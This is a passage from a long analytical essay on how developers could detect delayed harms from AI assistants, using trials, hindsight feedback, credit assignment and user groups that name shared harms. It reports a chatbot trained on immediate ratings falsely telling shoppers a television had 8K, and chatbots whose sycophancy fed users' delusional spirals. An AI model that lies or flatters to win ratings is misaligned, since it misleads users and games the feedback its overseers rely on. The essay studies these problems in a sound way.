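*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment that found smaller benefits. Before the 2020 election, researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered some of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay off for one, so that both groups experienced quitting. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.041 for Instagram users. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing 61 outcomes.

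People who left Facebook spent most of the time they saved on other phone apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it that way. This kind of trial therefore compares a product with whatever people do instead. If Ruth gave up her assistant and took her quarrels to an online forum, she might feel no better, and the trial would miss any harm that the assistant and the forum both cause.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, applied the method to AI. They randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for two weeks or one day, using a browser extension to block 36 websites. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. Two weeks after the break ended, this group was still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely.

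Most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. During the break, some participants asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues, and these small exchanges may have helped. Few people would think that asking AI for a recipe had made them lonelier. In written reflections, 42% of the two-week group said their social lives had changed little or not at all. A survey that asked people how AI had affected their social lives could easily have missed an effect that showed up in the group's average.

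The result needs to be replicated, because the effect was only a third as large as the researchers had planned for. In the two-week group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group, though adjusting for this difference gave similar results. Participants also knew how long they had been without AI, so their expectations could have affected their answers. Zhao and colleagues recruited only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, which may have excluded those most attached to it. They found no effect on emotional state, so the study gives no reason to think that two weeks without AI would relieve Ruth's tension.

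### Trials on one person

Ruth can't learn from any of these trials whether the assistant is making *her* tense. She could stop using it for a week and see whether she felt better, but an experiment with statins, which lower cholesterol, shows how badly this kind of test can mislead people.

*Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial* (Howard, Wood and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of 60 people who had given up statins because of side effects such as aching muscles. Each received twelve bottles, one a month in random order. Four contained statins, four contained identical dummy tablets and four were empty. The patients scored their symptoms every day on a scale up to 100. The average was 8.0 in months without tablets, 16.3 in months with statins and 15.4 in months with dummy tablets. The symptoms were real, but about 90% of the increase with statins came from taking a tablet of any kind.

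Patients could not have worked this out from the timing of their symptoms. Symptoms increased about as much when patients started dummy tablets as when they started statins, and decreased about as much when they stopped either one. On 55% of occasions, symptom scores fell by more than half within three days of stopping, and such quick relief would make the tablets seem to blame. *Why Do I Get Side Effects?* describes two patients whose symptoms continued all year regardless of what was in the bottle, although both had blamed statins when they stopped taking them. Half of the 60 patients were taking statins again six months after the trial.

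Ruth could similarly agree in advance to receive two versions of the assistant in random order, one of which takes her side less than the other, without being told which one she had each week. But she might well guess, and a quarrel that one version made worse could carry over into the following week, when she had the other.

A trial on one person also needs many weeks of data. If her weekly tension had a standard deviation of 10 points, by the same rule of thumb she would need 400 weeks with each version to detect a 2-point effect, or more than 15 years in total. Detecting a 10-point effect would still take 32 weeks in total. Howard and colleagues had meant to calculate each patient's response separately, but even with a year of data some of the individual figures were so erratic that they pooled the patients' data instead. Single-person trials are therefore useful for finding large effects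 that come and go quickly.

### Finding signals in vague complaints

A developer has to suspect a particular harm before it can design a trial. For drug regulators, many of these first suspicions come from reports by doctors and patients who think a medicine may have caused a problem. A single report of poor sleep is weak evidence because many people sleep badly, so regulators look for problems that make up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug.

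A developer could do this with complaints about different versions of an assistant. Users would not even need to suspect the assistant, as long as they mentioned their poor sleep somewhere, because the developer already knows which version they had. Suppose it has these invented reports:

| | Mentions poor sleep | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version X | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |
| All other versions | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

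The odds that a report on version X mentions poor sleep are 40 to 960, or 0.042. For the other versions, they are 100 to 9,900, or 0.010. Dividing the first by the second gives a reporting odds ratio of about 4.1. The 95% confidence interval is about 2.8 to 6.0, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

This is a good reason to investigate, but it does not prove that version X keeps people awake. Version X might be popular with students who stay up late, or a newspaper might have run a story about chatbots and insomnia the week version X was released. The statin trial shows that people can sincerely report symptoms caused by their expectations.

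The ratio can also rise when nobody is sleeping any worse, because it compares shares of reports, not rates among users. Suppose version X fixed a bug that would have caused another 960 complaints about something else. Without the fix, the same 40 reports of poor sleep would have given a ratio of only 2.1. A program that checks 1,000 combinations of version and symptom at a 5% significance level will also flag about 50 by chance.

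The developer could next read the 40 reports and compare users of similar ages at similar times of day. If the pattern remained, the developer could randomly assign people to version X or another version and ask all of them about their sleep, including people like Ruth, who would never send a report.

### What a comparison of groups can miss

A trial can only detect harms that somebody decided to measure. In the trial of warm and cold assistants, people felt better right after talking to a warm one, so a developer who measured only mood after each conversation would have approved of it. But asking about sleep, loneliness, tension and many other things makes false alarms more likely. With 20 unrelated measures and no real effects, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A developer can choose a few main measures in advance and treat any other apparent effects as hypotheses to test in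 the next trial.

Four weeks may also be too short. In the trial of going without AI, people's feelings of competence and autonomy were no different when the break ended, but were higher in the two-week group two weeks later. Researchers can follow people for longer without assigning them to groups, as in *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which links sustained companionship with chatbots to lower well-being among 439 people. But people who are becoming unhappy may also turn to chatbots, and this kind of study cannot fully separate the two explanations. Asking the same people again after a few months is fairly easy by comparison.

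If Ruth's partner uses the same assistant but gets the other version, each of them will feel some of the effects of both, and the difference between the groups will shrink. Assigning couples together avoids this but requires more people. If partners' levels of tension have a correlation of 0.3, each group needs 2,080 people instead of 1,600. Spillovers can be much wider on social media, where Allcott and colleagues warn that the effects of quitting might differ if many people quit at once.

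Companies routinely test versions of their products on users who do not know they are in a test, which is harder to defend when the company suspects that one version does harm. Kirk and colleagues obtained informed consent and gave people a "Report Harm" button during every conversation. People used it only for technical problems, so a button like this cannot replace measuring users' wellbeing. Telling people which harm to expect could produce it, as the dummy tablets did in the statin patients. Those patients had agreed to receive dummy tablets without knowing when, and a developer could ask for the same kind of consent. A test that removes a suspected harm would also be easier to justify than one that adds more of it.

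Finally, an average can hide a minority whom a version hurts badly. If nine users in ten become 1 point less tense and the tenth becomes 9 points more tense, the average does not change. Kirk and colleagues looked for such a minority by tracking each person's ratings. In 23% of people, liking for the assistant fell over the month while sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose, which the researchers regard as a sign of dependency. Based on their published ratios, about 25% of people with a warm assistant and 21% with a cold one showed this pattern, or one extra case for every 23 people given a warm assistant. Many of these cases may be trivial, because the researchers counted any rise or fall, however small.

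A trial can show whether a version harms a particular kind of user only if it includes enough of those users. If people in troubled relationships make up a tenth of users, a trial open to everyone would need 16,000 people per group to include 1,600 of them. Recruiting them directly would be much cheaper, but the developer would first have to suspect that they were at risk.

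## Asking again after the consequences

A trial needs thousands of people and a developer who already suspects a particular harm. A smaller change is to ask for the ordinary rating later, once people have followed the advice and can judge it by what happened instead of guessing how it will turn out. These later ratings are called hindsight feedback. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea into a training method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, in which a computer simulates the consequences so that nobody has to live through them.

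### Foresight value and hindsight value

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and asks a shop's chatbot about one that lacks it. A television with 8K is worth 1 to her, and one without it is worth −1. If she believes there is a probability p that this one has 8K, she expects it to be worth:

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

This is its **foresight value**, the benefit she expects given what she believes after the conversation. If the chatbot tells her the truth, p falls to 0 and the value to −1. If it falsely tells her that the television has 8K, p might rise to 0.9 and the value to 0.8. The false answer doesn't improve the television, but a customer who rates the chatbot at this point will rate that answer higher than the true one.

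**Hindsight value** replaces her beliefs about what will happen with predictions from a program called a world model. A developer can keep the conversation out of the world model's input, so nothing the chatbot tells her can affect the prediction. Buying this television is worth −1 however hopeful she feels. The chatbot can get a better score only by leading her to a better decision, such as buying a different television or none.

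In the full definition, the benefit is a sum over time in which each step counts γ times as much as the one before. A rater who waits N steps has seen all of it except the tail. Liang and colleagues prove that the missing tail can change the comparison between two options by at most:

γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

Here R is the gap between the best and worst possible step. If a step is a day, γ is 0.9 and R is 1, the limit is 9 points for an immediate rating, 4.3 after a week and 0.4 after a month. If someone cares more about the distant future and γ is 0.99, waiting a month reduces the limit only from 99 to 73. The result also assumes that raters correctly value whatever they have seen, apart from random error. Ruth violates this assumption because she lives through the tension without counting it against the assistant.

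### Training a shopping chatbot

The method has four steps:

1. A simulated customer talks to the chatbots of two shops and decides what to buy from each, if anything.
2. A world model simulates the outcome, such as whether the product has the feature the customer needed.
3. A rater who knows the outcome as well as the conversation picks the shop that gave better service.
4. Training makes the chatbot more likely to answer as the preferred one did.

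Ordinary RLHF skips the second step. Liang and colleagues used a large language model as customer, world model and rater, and collected 10,000 training comparisons for each kind of task. They mostly used "partial hindsight", in which the rater learns only about the product the customer bought.

They scored each purchase by its true utility. Buying nothing scored 0 and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. A suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1. These are the results for one small chatbot, Llama-2-7B:

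| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, simulated by a larger model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The chatbot trained on immediate feedback delighted customers, but most of them bought the wrong product. In one example, the shop had two 8K televisions and a cheaper one, at $1,010, whose resolution was not specified in the product details. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback recommended the cheapest one and claimed that it had 8K. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the cheaper of the two 8K televisions. Tests with restaurant recommendations and online courses showed the same pattern.

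Some of the honesty carried over to other subjects. Hindsight training on shopping alone raised a Llama-3-8B chatbot's average score on tests for made-up facts from 0.44 to 0.50, but it barely changed a measure of how far answers shifted to suit the user's opinions, which went from 0.685 to 0.667. The second result matters more for Ruth, because her assistant tells her nothing false.

### Two hundred shoppers

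Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people online to shop with one of two chatbots. Each person had a requirement for the product, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
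|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings did not distinguish between the chatbots, and the second ratings clearly did. But the typical session lasted about five minutes, and participants learned the consequences from a message on the screen. The study shows that people revise a rating when they are told plainly how things turned out, but not that they would work this out for themselves given a month.

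The raters in training were simulated, so the researchers checked them against people. In ten scenarios, 30 people each chose between two shops, and the language model agreed with the majority every time. With so few scenarios, a model that agreed with majorities only 80% of the time would still match all ten about once in nine attempts. Comparing the model with the majority also leaves out anyone whom the popular shop served badly.

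### Harms missing from the simulation

A simulated outcome can include a harm only if the simulator has some basis for predicting it. In the shopping tasks, the facts that decided the outcome were already in a table of product features. Nobody has similar data on how an hour of sympathetic advice affects Ruth's next day. A simulator might write that she felt calmer and raised the matter politely, and a rater who read this would prefer the sympathetic answer even more.

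Liang and colleagues reply that errors in the world model do not depend on what the chatbot tells the user, so the chatbot has no incentive to distort them. This answers a worry about manipulation, but raters still cannot see a harm that is missing from every simulated future. With the earlier numbers for Ruth's two answers, raters would have to see the tension in about 38% of the simulated futures before the reward model scored the less sympathetic answer higher.

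The objection is weaker than it first looks, because the simulator may have information that the rater lacks. Psychologists have written a great deal about how dwelling on a grievance prolongs it, and a language model trained on their work could plausibly predict this effect for Ruth even though she has never thought of it. A developer could also give the simulator the findings of a trial. Simulation is therefore a reasonable way to check thousands of new conversations for a known harm, but a poor way to discover an unknown one.

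Even a known fact can't improve a rating if the rater doesn't see it. In one of the paper's failure cases, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one for $950 and one for $770. The chatbot trained with partial hindsight mentioned only the $950 model, and the customer bought it. Partial hindsight gave the rater no information about the cheaper model, so training had not taught the chatbot to mention it.

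### Waiting for real consequences

Researchers can also ask real people again later, without a simulator. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. About 95% answered follow-up questions two to three weeks later, and three quarters of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice.

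Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared. Asking only on the day would have made the advice look harmful, so asking again later can also show that an assistant's advice did no lasting harm.

The follow-up included the question "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" On a five-point scale, people who had followed the advice answered about one point higher than people who had not. The difference was the same for suggestions about hobbies, and neither group had higher well-being than the other at the follow-up. The higher answers therefore don't prove that the advice worked, though a developer could easily take them as proof. Luettgau and colleagues suspect that people who are ready to make changes may both follow advice and feel better anyway.

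Ruth would probably give the assistant five out of five after a month. The shoppers lowered their ratings because a message told them the product was wrong, and she gets no such message. Asking her separately about her month would reveal her tension, but the developer would still need a comparison group to find the cause. Delayed ratings work best where the result is obvious and clearly follows from the advice, as when someone's visa application fails because the assistant named the wrong form.

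Waiting does not help if the user has come to believe something false. Suppose the assistant persuades Ruth, wrongly, that her partner is trying to control her, and she leaves him. A month later she will judge the result using the belief that the assistant gave her, and may call it the best advice she ever had. Claude users who had adopted false beliefs also tended to approve. Keeping the conversation out of a world model's input is easy, but nobody can keep it out of Ruth's memory. (The conversations may also have changed what she wants, which is a separate problem for training.)

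### How people remember discomfort

A user who sees the connection must still remember the month accurately. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) gave 32 students two unpleasant experiences, in varying order. In the short trial, students held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed by about one degree. The extra 30 seconds were still uncomfortable, but less so for most students.

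Students turned a dial to report their discomfort from 0 to 14. Their discomfort averaged about 8.4 after 60 seconds in both trials, then fell by 2.65 during the long trial's extra 30 seconds. The long trial included all the discomfort of the short one, plus more. But when students had to choose one to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the long one. They also tended to say it had caused less discomfort overall, although only six thought it had been shorter. In a second experiment without the dial, 24 of 37 people made the same choice.

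Kahneman and colleagues explain this by a pattern they had seen before, in which people judge an unpleasant episode by roughly the average of its worst and last moments and give little weight to how long it lasted. That average is about 8.4 for the short trial and about 7.0 for the long one, whose last moment was only about 5.7. The worst and last moments of a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, also predicted how patients rated the procedure, both immediately and a month later. Its length, which ranged from 4 to 69 minutes, made no significant difference.

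If Ruth's tension is 6 out of 10 for 28 days, then 2 during a happy final weekend, her daily average is 5.7, but the average of her worst day and her last day is 4. If she judged the month by the second average, the good weekend would hide much of the earlier tension. This is only an illustration, since 90 seconds in cold water are very different from a month at home, and Kahneman and colleagues do not claim that people always neglect duration.

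If people remember endings best, training an assistant on remembered satisfaction could teach it to earn undeserved ratings by ending every conversation pleasantly without improving the rest.

Asking people how they feel today avoids most of the problem. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, point out that repeated diaries and long-running panels are hard to scale. A developer could instead ask each user one question on one random day of the month. With 30,000 users, this would give about 1,000 answers for each day and a fair picture of the average user's tension, but almost no information about Ruth's month.

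### Which of thirty conversations to blame

Suppose the developer has a bad score for Ruth's month and good reason to blame the assistant. The score covers thirty conversations, but training has to make particular answers less likely. Deciding how much each earlier action contributed to a later result is called credit assignment. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) counts 56 core methods for it in language models.

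The crudest method divides the score equally, so each of the 30 conversations in a month scored −30 gets −1. Comparing users allows a better division. Suppose the assistant took Ruth's side on 20 evenings and not on the other 10, and her month scored −30. It took another user's side on 5 evenings and not on the other 25, and that user's month scored +15. If each kind of evening always has the same effect, the only values that fit both totals are −2 for taking the user's side and +1 for not doing so. Neither user had to know these effects. With thousands of users, a program can look for the values that fit best.

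The weakness is that users differ in other ways. People in the worst relationships have more to complain about, so they may both get more sympathy and have worse months. The developer could fix this by running a trial that randomly varies how often the assistant takes people's side.

Another method, RUDDER, learns to predict the final score from everything that has happened so far, then credits each step with the change in the prediction. If Ruth mentions on the twelfth night that she has stopped sleeping, the prediction drops and RUDDER attributes the drop to the twelfth conversation, although the eleven before it may have done the damage.

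A language model can also divide an overall rating among the remarks in a conversation. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) describes a system that does this using a transcript and one rating of how the conversation made the listener feel. The remarks' shares must add up to that rating. The training data came from 1,656 recorded video calls, and people judged the resulting chatbot's conversation to be better than that of chatbots trained with earlier methods. But the model divides the rating according to which remarks seem important, so it might blame the one evening when the assistant was curt and miss the real cause.

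Distant results also give very weak guidance about single answers. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in Ash, a mental health chatbot. The team trained a model to predict what users would do after each reply, including whether they would return days later. The predicted chance of returning barely differed between possible replies. In simulated conversations, choosing replies by a mixture of 26 signals raised predicted return about twice as much as choosing by predicted return alone. Many of these signals were more immediate, such as users gaining an insight or complaining. In a three-week test with about 6,700 users in each group, a chatbot trained on this mixture raised the share who returned after a week by 2.6 percentage points.

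Immediate signals bring back the old problem, though. Rewarding only the user's agreement raised predicted return almost as much as rewarding the full mixture did, but simulated users wrote less and disclosed less distress. Rewarding long messages elicited rumination. Return is also a doubtful goal, since Ruth comes back every night. Zhu and colleagues would have preferred to measure symptoms of depression, but questionnaires are a burden and many people drop out. They cite evidence that people who use Ash more also improve more, but this could be partly because people who are improving keep using it.

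Finally, the harm may come from several conversations together. Suppose that talking about the quarrel does Ruth no harm until she has done it ten times in a month, and then harms her by 30 units. One method in the survey scores a conversation by what would have changed without it. With 29 left, she would still be far past ten, so each of the thirty gets a score of zero. Another method, the Shapley value, averages the difference a conversation makes over every order in which the thirty could have come, and gives each a score of −1. These scores add up to the full harm, but they penalise the first evening as much as the tenth. The reward model would need the earlier conversations as input, along with tonight's, to learn that the tenth evening on the same quarrel calls for a different answer.

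## Groups that work out a name for a shared harm

Delayed ratings and trials both need somebody to think of the right question first. A developer will not ask whether an assistant leaves people rehearsing arguments at breakfast until somebody has noticed that it might. Ruth would struggle to notice this because she has only her own month to look at and plenty of other things to blame. If ten people in her position compared their months, they might find that they all rehearse arguments at breakfast.

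### How consciousness-raising groups worked

Women's groups in the United States developed a way of doing this in the late 1960s, which they called consciousness-raising. The women took a question, such as what happens to a relationship when the man earns more or less than the woman, and went round the room answering it from their own lives. Set out as a procedure, the method has four steps, though few groups followed it so neatly:

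1. Each person describes something that happened to her.
2. The group looks for what recurs.
3. Somebody proposes a name or an explanation.
4. The group tries it on new cases, including those of people who were not in the room.

Lin Farley's group at Cornell, which Carmita Wood began working with in 1975, went through all four. Its members tried "sexual intimidation" and "sexual coercion" before settling on "sexual harassment", because they wanted a term that covered subtle pestering as well as open threats. Around the time of their speak-out, they also gave out a questionnaire, and about 70% of the 155 women who answered said they had experienced such treatment. Women who had been harassed were probably more likely to answer, so the figure is a poor estimate of how common harassment was. But the answers showed that women outside the group recognised the description.

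The historical evidence is thinner than the story's fame suggests. Clanchy's account of the naming relies on a 1999 history by the feminist writer Susan Brownmiller, which draws on participants' memories. The groups people remember are also the ones whose names caught on. Nobody knows how many groups found nothing, or agreed on a name for something that turned out not to exist, so the record shows that the method can work but not how often.

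### Users who test a system together

In 2020, Twitter users began to suspect that the site's automatic photo cropping favoured white faces over Black ones. They posted test pictures, built on one another's results and offered counter-evidence. Someone who had seen only one badly cropped photo would have had little to complain about. Twitter ran its own tests, found a small bias in favour of white faces, and in 2021 stopped cropping ordinary photos in its phone apps.

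For *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (2022), DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues asked 23 people to spend two weeks looking out for harmful behaviour in search engines and other systems. The participants sent in 160 reports, 74 from ordinary use and 86 from deliberately looking for harm. Groups of three to five then discussed a selection of the reports in four workshops.

The groups were good at asking what a report had left out. According to one report, YouTube kept recommending videos aimed at men to somebody who had searched for game design. The group wanted to know the user's age, gender and previous searches, and whether they had personalised adverts switched on. Another group discussed an image search for "person with disability" that returned mostly canes and wheelchairs. They connected it with depression and other invisible conditions, and with doctors who do not believe patients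 about pain.

When working alone, some participants had searched for a term because they expected a biased result, then concluded, on little or no evidence, that they had found one. The researchers had also first shown everyone searches with known biases, which may have shaped what participants looked for. The study did not test whether the same people would have asked equally good questions if they had kept working alone. It ended with participants writing reports, and one wanted to send theirs to a news agency because the developers might ignore it.

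Other projects have tried to make such reports more useful to developers. In *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 45 people spent three weeks examining the image generator Stable Diffusion on a website where they could compare pictures side by side and discuss one another's findings. Ten professional generative AI developers looked at the results and could imagine using them in their work, which is encouraging but far from fixing anything. *End-User Audits* (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar tool for people without technical training. According to Stanford, people who used it to check a program that scores comments for toxicity found the problems experts already knew about and some biases that nobody had flagged.

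All these groups could look at the evidence together on a screen. Ruth's transcripts contain thirty sensible answers, so a group trying to understand her trouble would have to compare evenings and mornings as well as outputs.

### Workshops on how a chatbot should behave

For *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) held eight online focus groups with 44 people in the United States, with separate groups for women and for Latino, African American and Southeast Asian participants. Participants discussed chatbot conversations chosen because they were neither clearly fine nor clearly offensive. In one, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship, and the chatbot answers that after five years in industry the user is "no longer considered underprivileged". A low rating would have shown only that someone disliked the answer. The group explained that the chatbot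 had jumped to a conclusion from very little information and could put someone off higher education altogether.

The researchers turned such comments into 38 rules and compared them with rules that three developers had published. The table shows three of the ten kinds of rule as a share of each set.

| Kind of rule | Focus groups | Claude | Sparrow (DeepMind) | Llama 2 (Meta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
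| Do no harm | 11% | 30% | 38% | 73% |
| Be impartial | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Don't presume or sound too certain | 13% | 5% | 4% | 0% |

The sample conversations were about stereotypes and prejudice, which probably explains why impartiality came up so often. The participants did not write the rules or talk to the chatbot. The researchers, who all worked at Google DeepMind, did not train a model on the rules, and they say it remains to be seen whether such rules reduce harm better than rules written by a developer.

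OpenAI ran a larger programme in 2023, giving ten teams $100,000 each to design ways for the public to influence how its models behave. It wanted methods that could scale, and it wanted them tried on at least 500 people. Moats and Ganguly (2025) interviewed or wrote to members of six of the teams for *Bringing AI participation down to scale*. Most teams had asked people for general principles, though they could have asked about problems instead. Some suspected that OpenAI already had its own plan. OpenAI did invite a few of them to work with it, but Moats and Ganguly had not yet heard a clear account of how it would use the results.

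They also held a small, informal focus group with teachers in Kolkata who used ChatGPT to write quiz questions. The researchers expected complaints that the examples were too Western and asked whether foxes were a problem, but the teachers did not mind them. One teacher worried that if teachers all over the country used ChatGPT, the questions would become so alike that students could predict them. Rating quizzes one at a time could not reveal this problem, because each quiz might be good on its own, as each of Ruth's answers is.

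### People who compared their chatbot conversations

The Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation, runs a support group that is the nearest equivalent to Farley's group for chatbot users. It grew out of a few people talking on Reddit and had around 200 members by January 2026, according to Michigan Public (2026). The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* reports about 400 members, with some 20 at each weekly meeting. Some members are recovering from what they call "spirals", in which intense use of a chatbot ends in an unhealthy attachment, a break with reality or a mental health crisis. Others are their friends and relatives.

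In Futurism's *Reality Check*, a moderator says the group exists to support people afterwards and to help others break out while it is happening. Members have also found patterns by comparing their stories. The National's *AI users are reporting spirals into paranoia, delusion and psychosis* (2025) describes a fairly new member who was frightened to see other people doing the same things he had done six months before. The same moderator told The Hustle that he sees three kinds of delusion: scientific, spiritual, and a "persecutorial" kind in which the chatbot flatters the user through some personal conflict. The last sounds like a far more severe form of Ruth's trouble.

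For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained the conversations of 19 people who had been harmed, many of them from this group. The researchers drew up 28 categories and used a language model to apply them to 391,562 messages. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. Conversations also tended to continue much longer after a message expressing romantic interest or friendship, a pattern that a rating of a single answer could not capture.

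The researchers made no comparison with ordinary users, so it is hard to say how unusual that 80% is. They also left out conversations that showed no sign of delusion, so Ruth's would not have been included. Although the members had their own word, "spiral", the researchers chose the categories.

By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had both added mental health safeguards. They were also facing alarming news stories, and OpenAI faced several lawsuits, so nobody can tell how much the support group contributed.

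### How a developer could do this

A developer could borrow most of this, in five steps:

1. Collect episodes from people who talk to the assistant most evenings about someone close to them.
2. Let the participants sort the episodes.
3. Draft a category in their words.
4. Find out whether other people recognise it.
5. Apply it to old conversations.

Ruth will not reply to an invitation for people whom AI has harmed if she blames the winter. Organizers should instead invite people who use the assistant in a certain way, whether or not anything is wrong, and ask each of them to describe one evening and the following morning.

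*Moving Towards Epistemic Autonomy* (Ajmani, Bhatt and DeVito, 2025) proposes a procedure for the sorting that keeps researchers in the background. Participants write accounts of their experiences, using optional prompts, then read them together. As they discuss each account, a researcher writes down what the participants notice on sticky notes. Every few accounts, the participants add notes, discard some and regroup the rest. They also check what the researchers later write. The notes can record differences as well as similarities, which is sensible because a group told to find a common theme will usually find one.

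Suppose six people in a group of ten say they had begun composing tomorrow's argument before they finished reading the answer, and the group calls this "rehearsing". A useful draft definition would say what counts, such as returning to the same quarrel night after night and leaving with new points to make, and what only nearly counts, such as preparing once for a difficult talk with a manager. Moore and colleagues gave up to a dozen examples of each kind for their categories, with reasons. Experts can also help at this stage. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) describes a test of health chatbots whose categories came from both community data and specialists.

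When the developer relabels old data, the new label has to cover a run of evenings, since no single answer is at fault. The developer should also keep Ruth's thumbs-up, because it accurately records that she liked the answers.

### How a name can do damage

People can start to feel a harm because they have heard of it. This is called a nocebo effect, and it explains most of the symptoms in the statin trial. In 2014, Fiona Crichton and colleagues in New Zealand exposed 54 people to ten minutes of infrasound, which is too low to hear, and ten minutes of silence that the participants believed was infrasound. Those who had first watched a film about the symptoms wind turbines supposedly cause reported more symptoms during both. If a developer announced that its assistant might cause "rehearsing", some contented users would probably begin to feel tense after using it.

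The meaning of a name can also broaden. The psychologist Nick Haslam argued in 2016 that concepts of harm such as bullying, trauma and abuse had come to cover new kinds of cases and milder ones, which he calls concept creep. "Bullying" once meant repeated, deliberate cruelty by stronger children towards weaker ones. Psychologists later applied it to adults at work, and to behaviour that was less clearly repeated or deliberate. Haslam does not think this is always bad, since a narrow definition can leave out people who are badly hurt. Farley's group chose a broad term on purpose. But if "rehearsing" came to mean thinking about any conversation in advance, a model that a developer had trained to avoid it might refuse to help someone ask for a pay rise.

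The worst outcome is a name that assumes the wrong cause. Some people attribute headaches, fatigue and other symptoms to phones and power lines, and call their condition electromagnetic hypersensitivity. A 2005 review by James Rubin and colleagues covered 31 blind experiments with 725 such people, and found no robust evidence that they could detect electromagnetic fields or that real fields made them feel worse than fake ones. Their symptoms were real, but the name brings together people who share the theory, and each new member seems to confirm it.

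The term "AI psychosis" may carry a similar risk. Ashleigh Golden, an adjunct clinical assistant professor of psychiatry at Stanford, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that it isn't in any diagnostic manual but describes a real and worrying pattern. Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions" because psychosis normally involves symptoms besides delusions. A developer would do better to choose a name that describes what people do or feel, such as "rehearsing", and not include a cause until a trial has tested it.

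Leaving a harm unnamed is also risky. Wendy Sanford thought her depression was her own failing until she learned a name for it at a workshop. The dangers of naming a harm are a reason to test a name before publicising it, and some tests only work then because they need people who have never heard the name.

### Testing a new category

Asking users whether a new category describes them is the easiest way to test it, but also the weakest. In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer reported giving 39 students the same personality profile and telling each of them it was theirs alone. On average, they rated its accuracy at 4.3 out of 5. A developer should therefore mix the new category with invented ones that sound equally plausible. If 60% of users say that "rehearsing" describes them and 55% say the same of an invented category, the result is little evidence that the group has discovered anything.

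In blind labelling, two people label the same conversations separately, without knowing how the users felt or what anyone hopes to find. Simple agreement can flatter a category that rarely applies, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people each apply the label "rehearsing" to 10% of conversations at random, they will agree on 82% of conversations (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so if they actually agree on 90%, kappa is only 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. Moore and colleagues report a kappa of 0.61 among their human labellers and 0.57 between humans and the language model, where 1 is perfect agreement. These values are respectable for a subject this hard to define, but many individual labels could still be wrong.

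Those mistakes matter more when a harm is rare. Suppose 100 users in 10,000 are rehearsing, and an automatic labeller catches 80 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It will flag 575 people, and only about one in seven of them will be rehearsing. Moore and colleagues dealt with this by requiring a higher score before the model could apply their most serious categories, which misses more real cases but raises fewer false alarms.

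Good agreement shows only that people can apply a category consistently. To test whether "rehearsing" is related to harm, the developer could ask new users how tense they are, ask again a month later without mentioning the assistant, and have someone label their conversations without seeing the answers. The label should predict a rise in tension better than things the developer already records, such as how many evenings people spent discussing a quarrel. If it does no better, it may only identify people in unhappy relationships.

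Even if a label passes, what it names could be a sign of tension rather than its cause, so the next step would be a trial that varies how the assistant responds to a recurring quarrel. Labels that fail should be dropped; Moore and colleagues began with 53 categories and kept 28.

### Who is missing and who owns the name

In 1963 Betty Friedan wrote about "the problem that has no name", the dissatisfaction of many American women. As Clanchy recounts, bell hooks later objected that Friedan had used "women" to mean white, middle-class women, which hid the different problems of working-class women and women of colour. A group that finds words for its own members' problems can make other people's problems harder to recognise.

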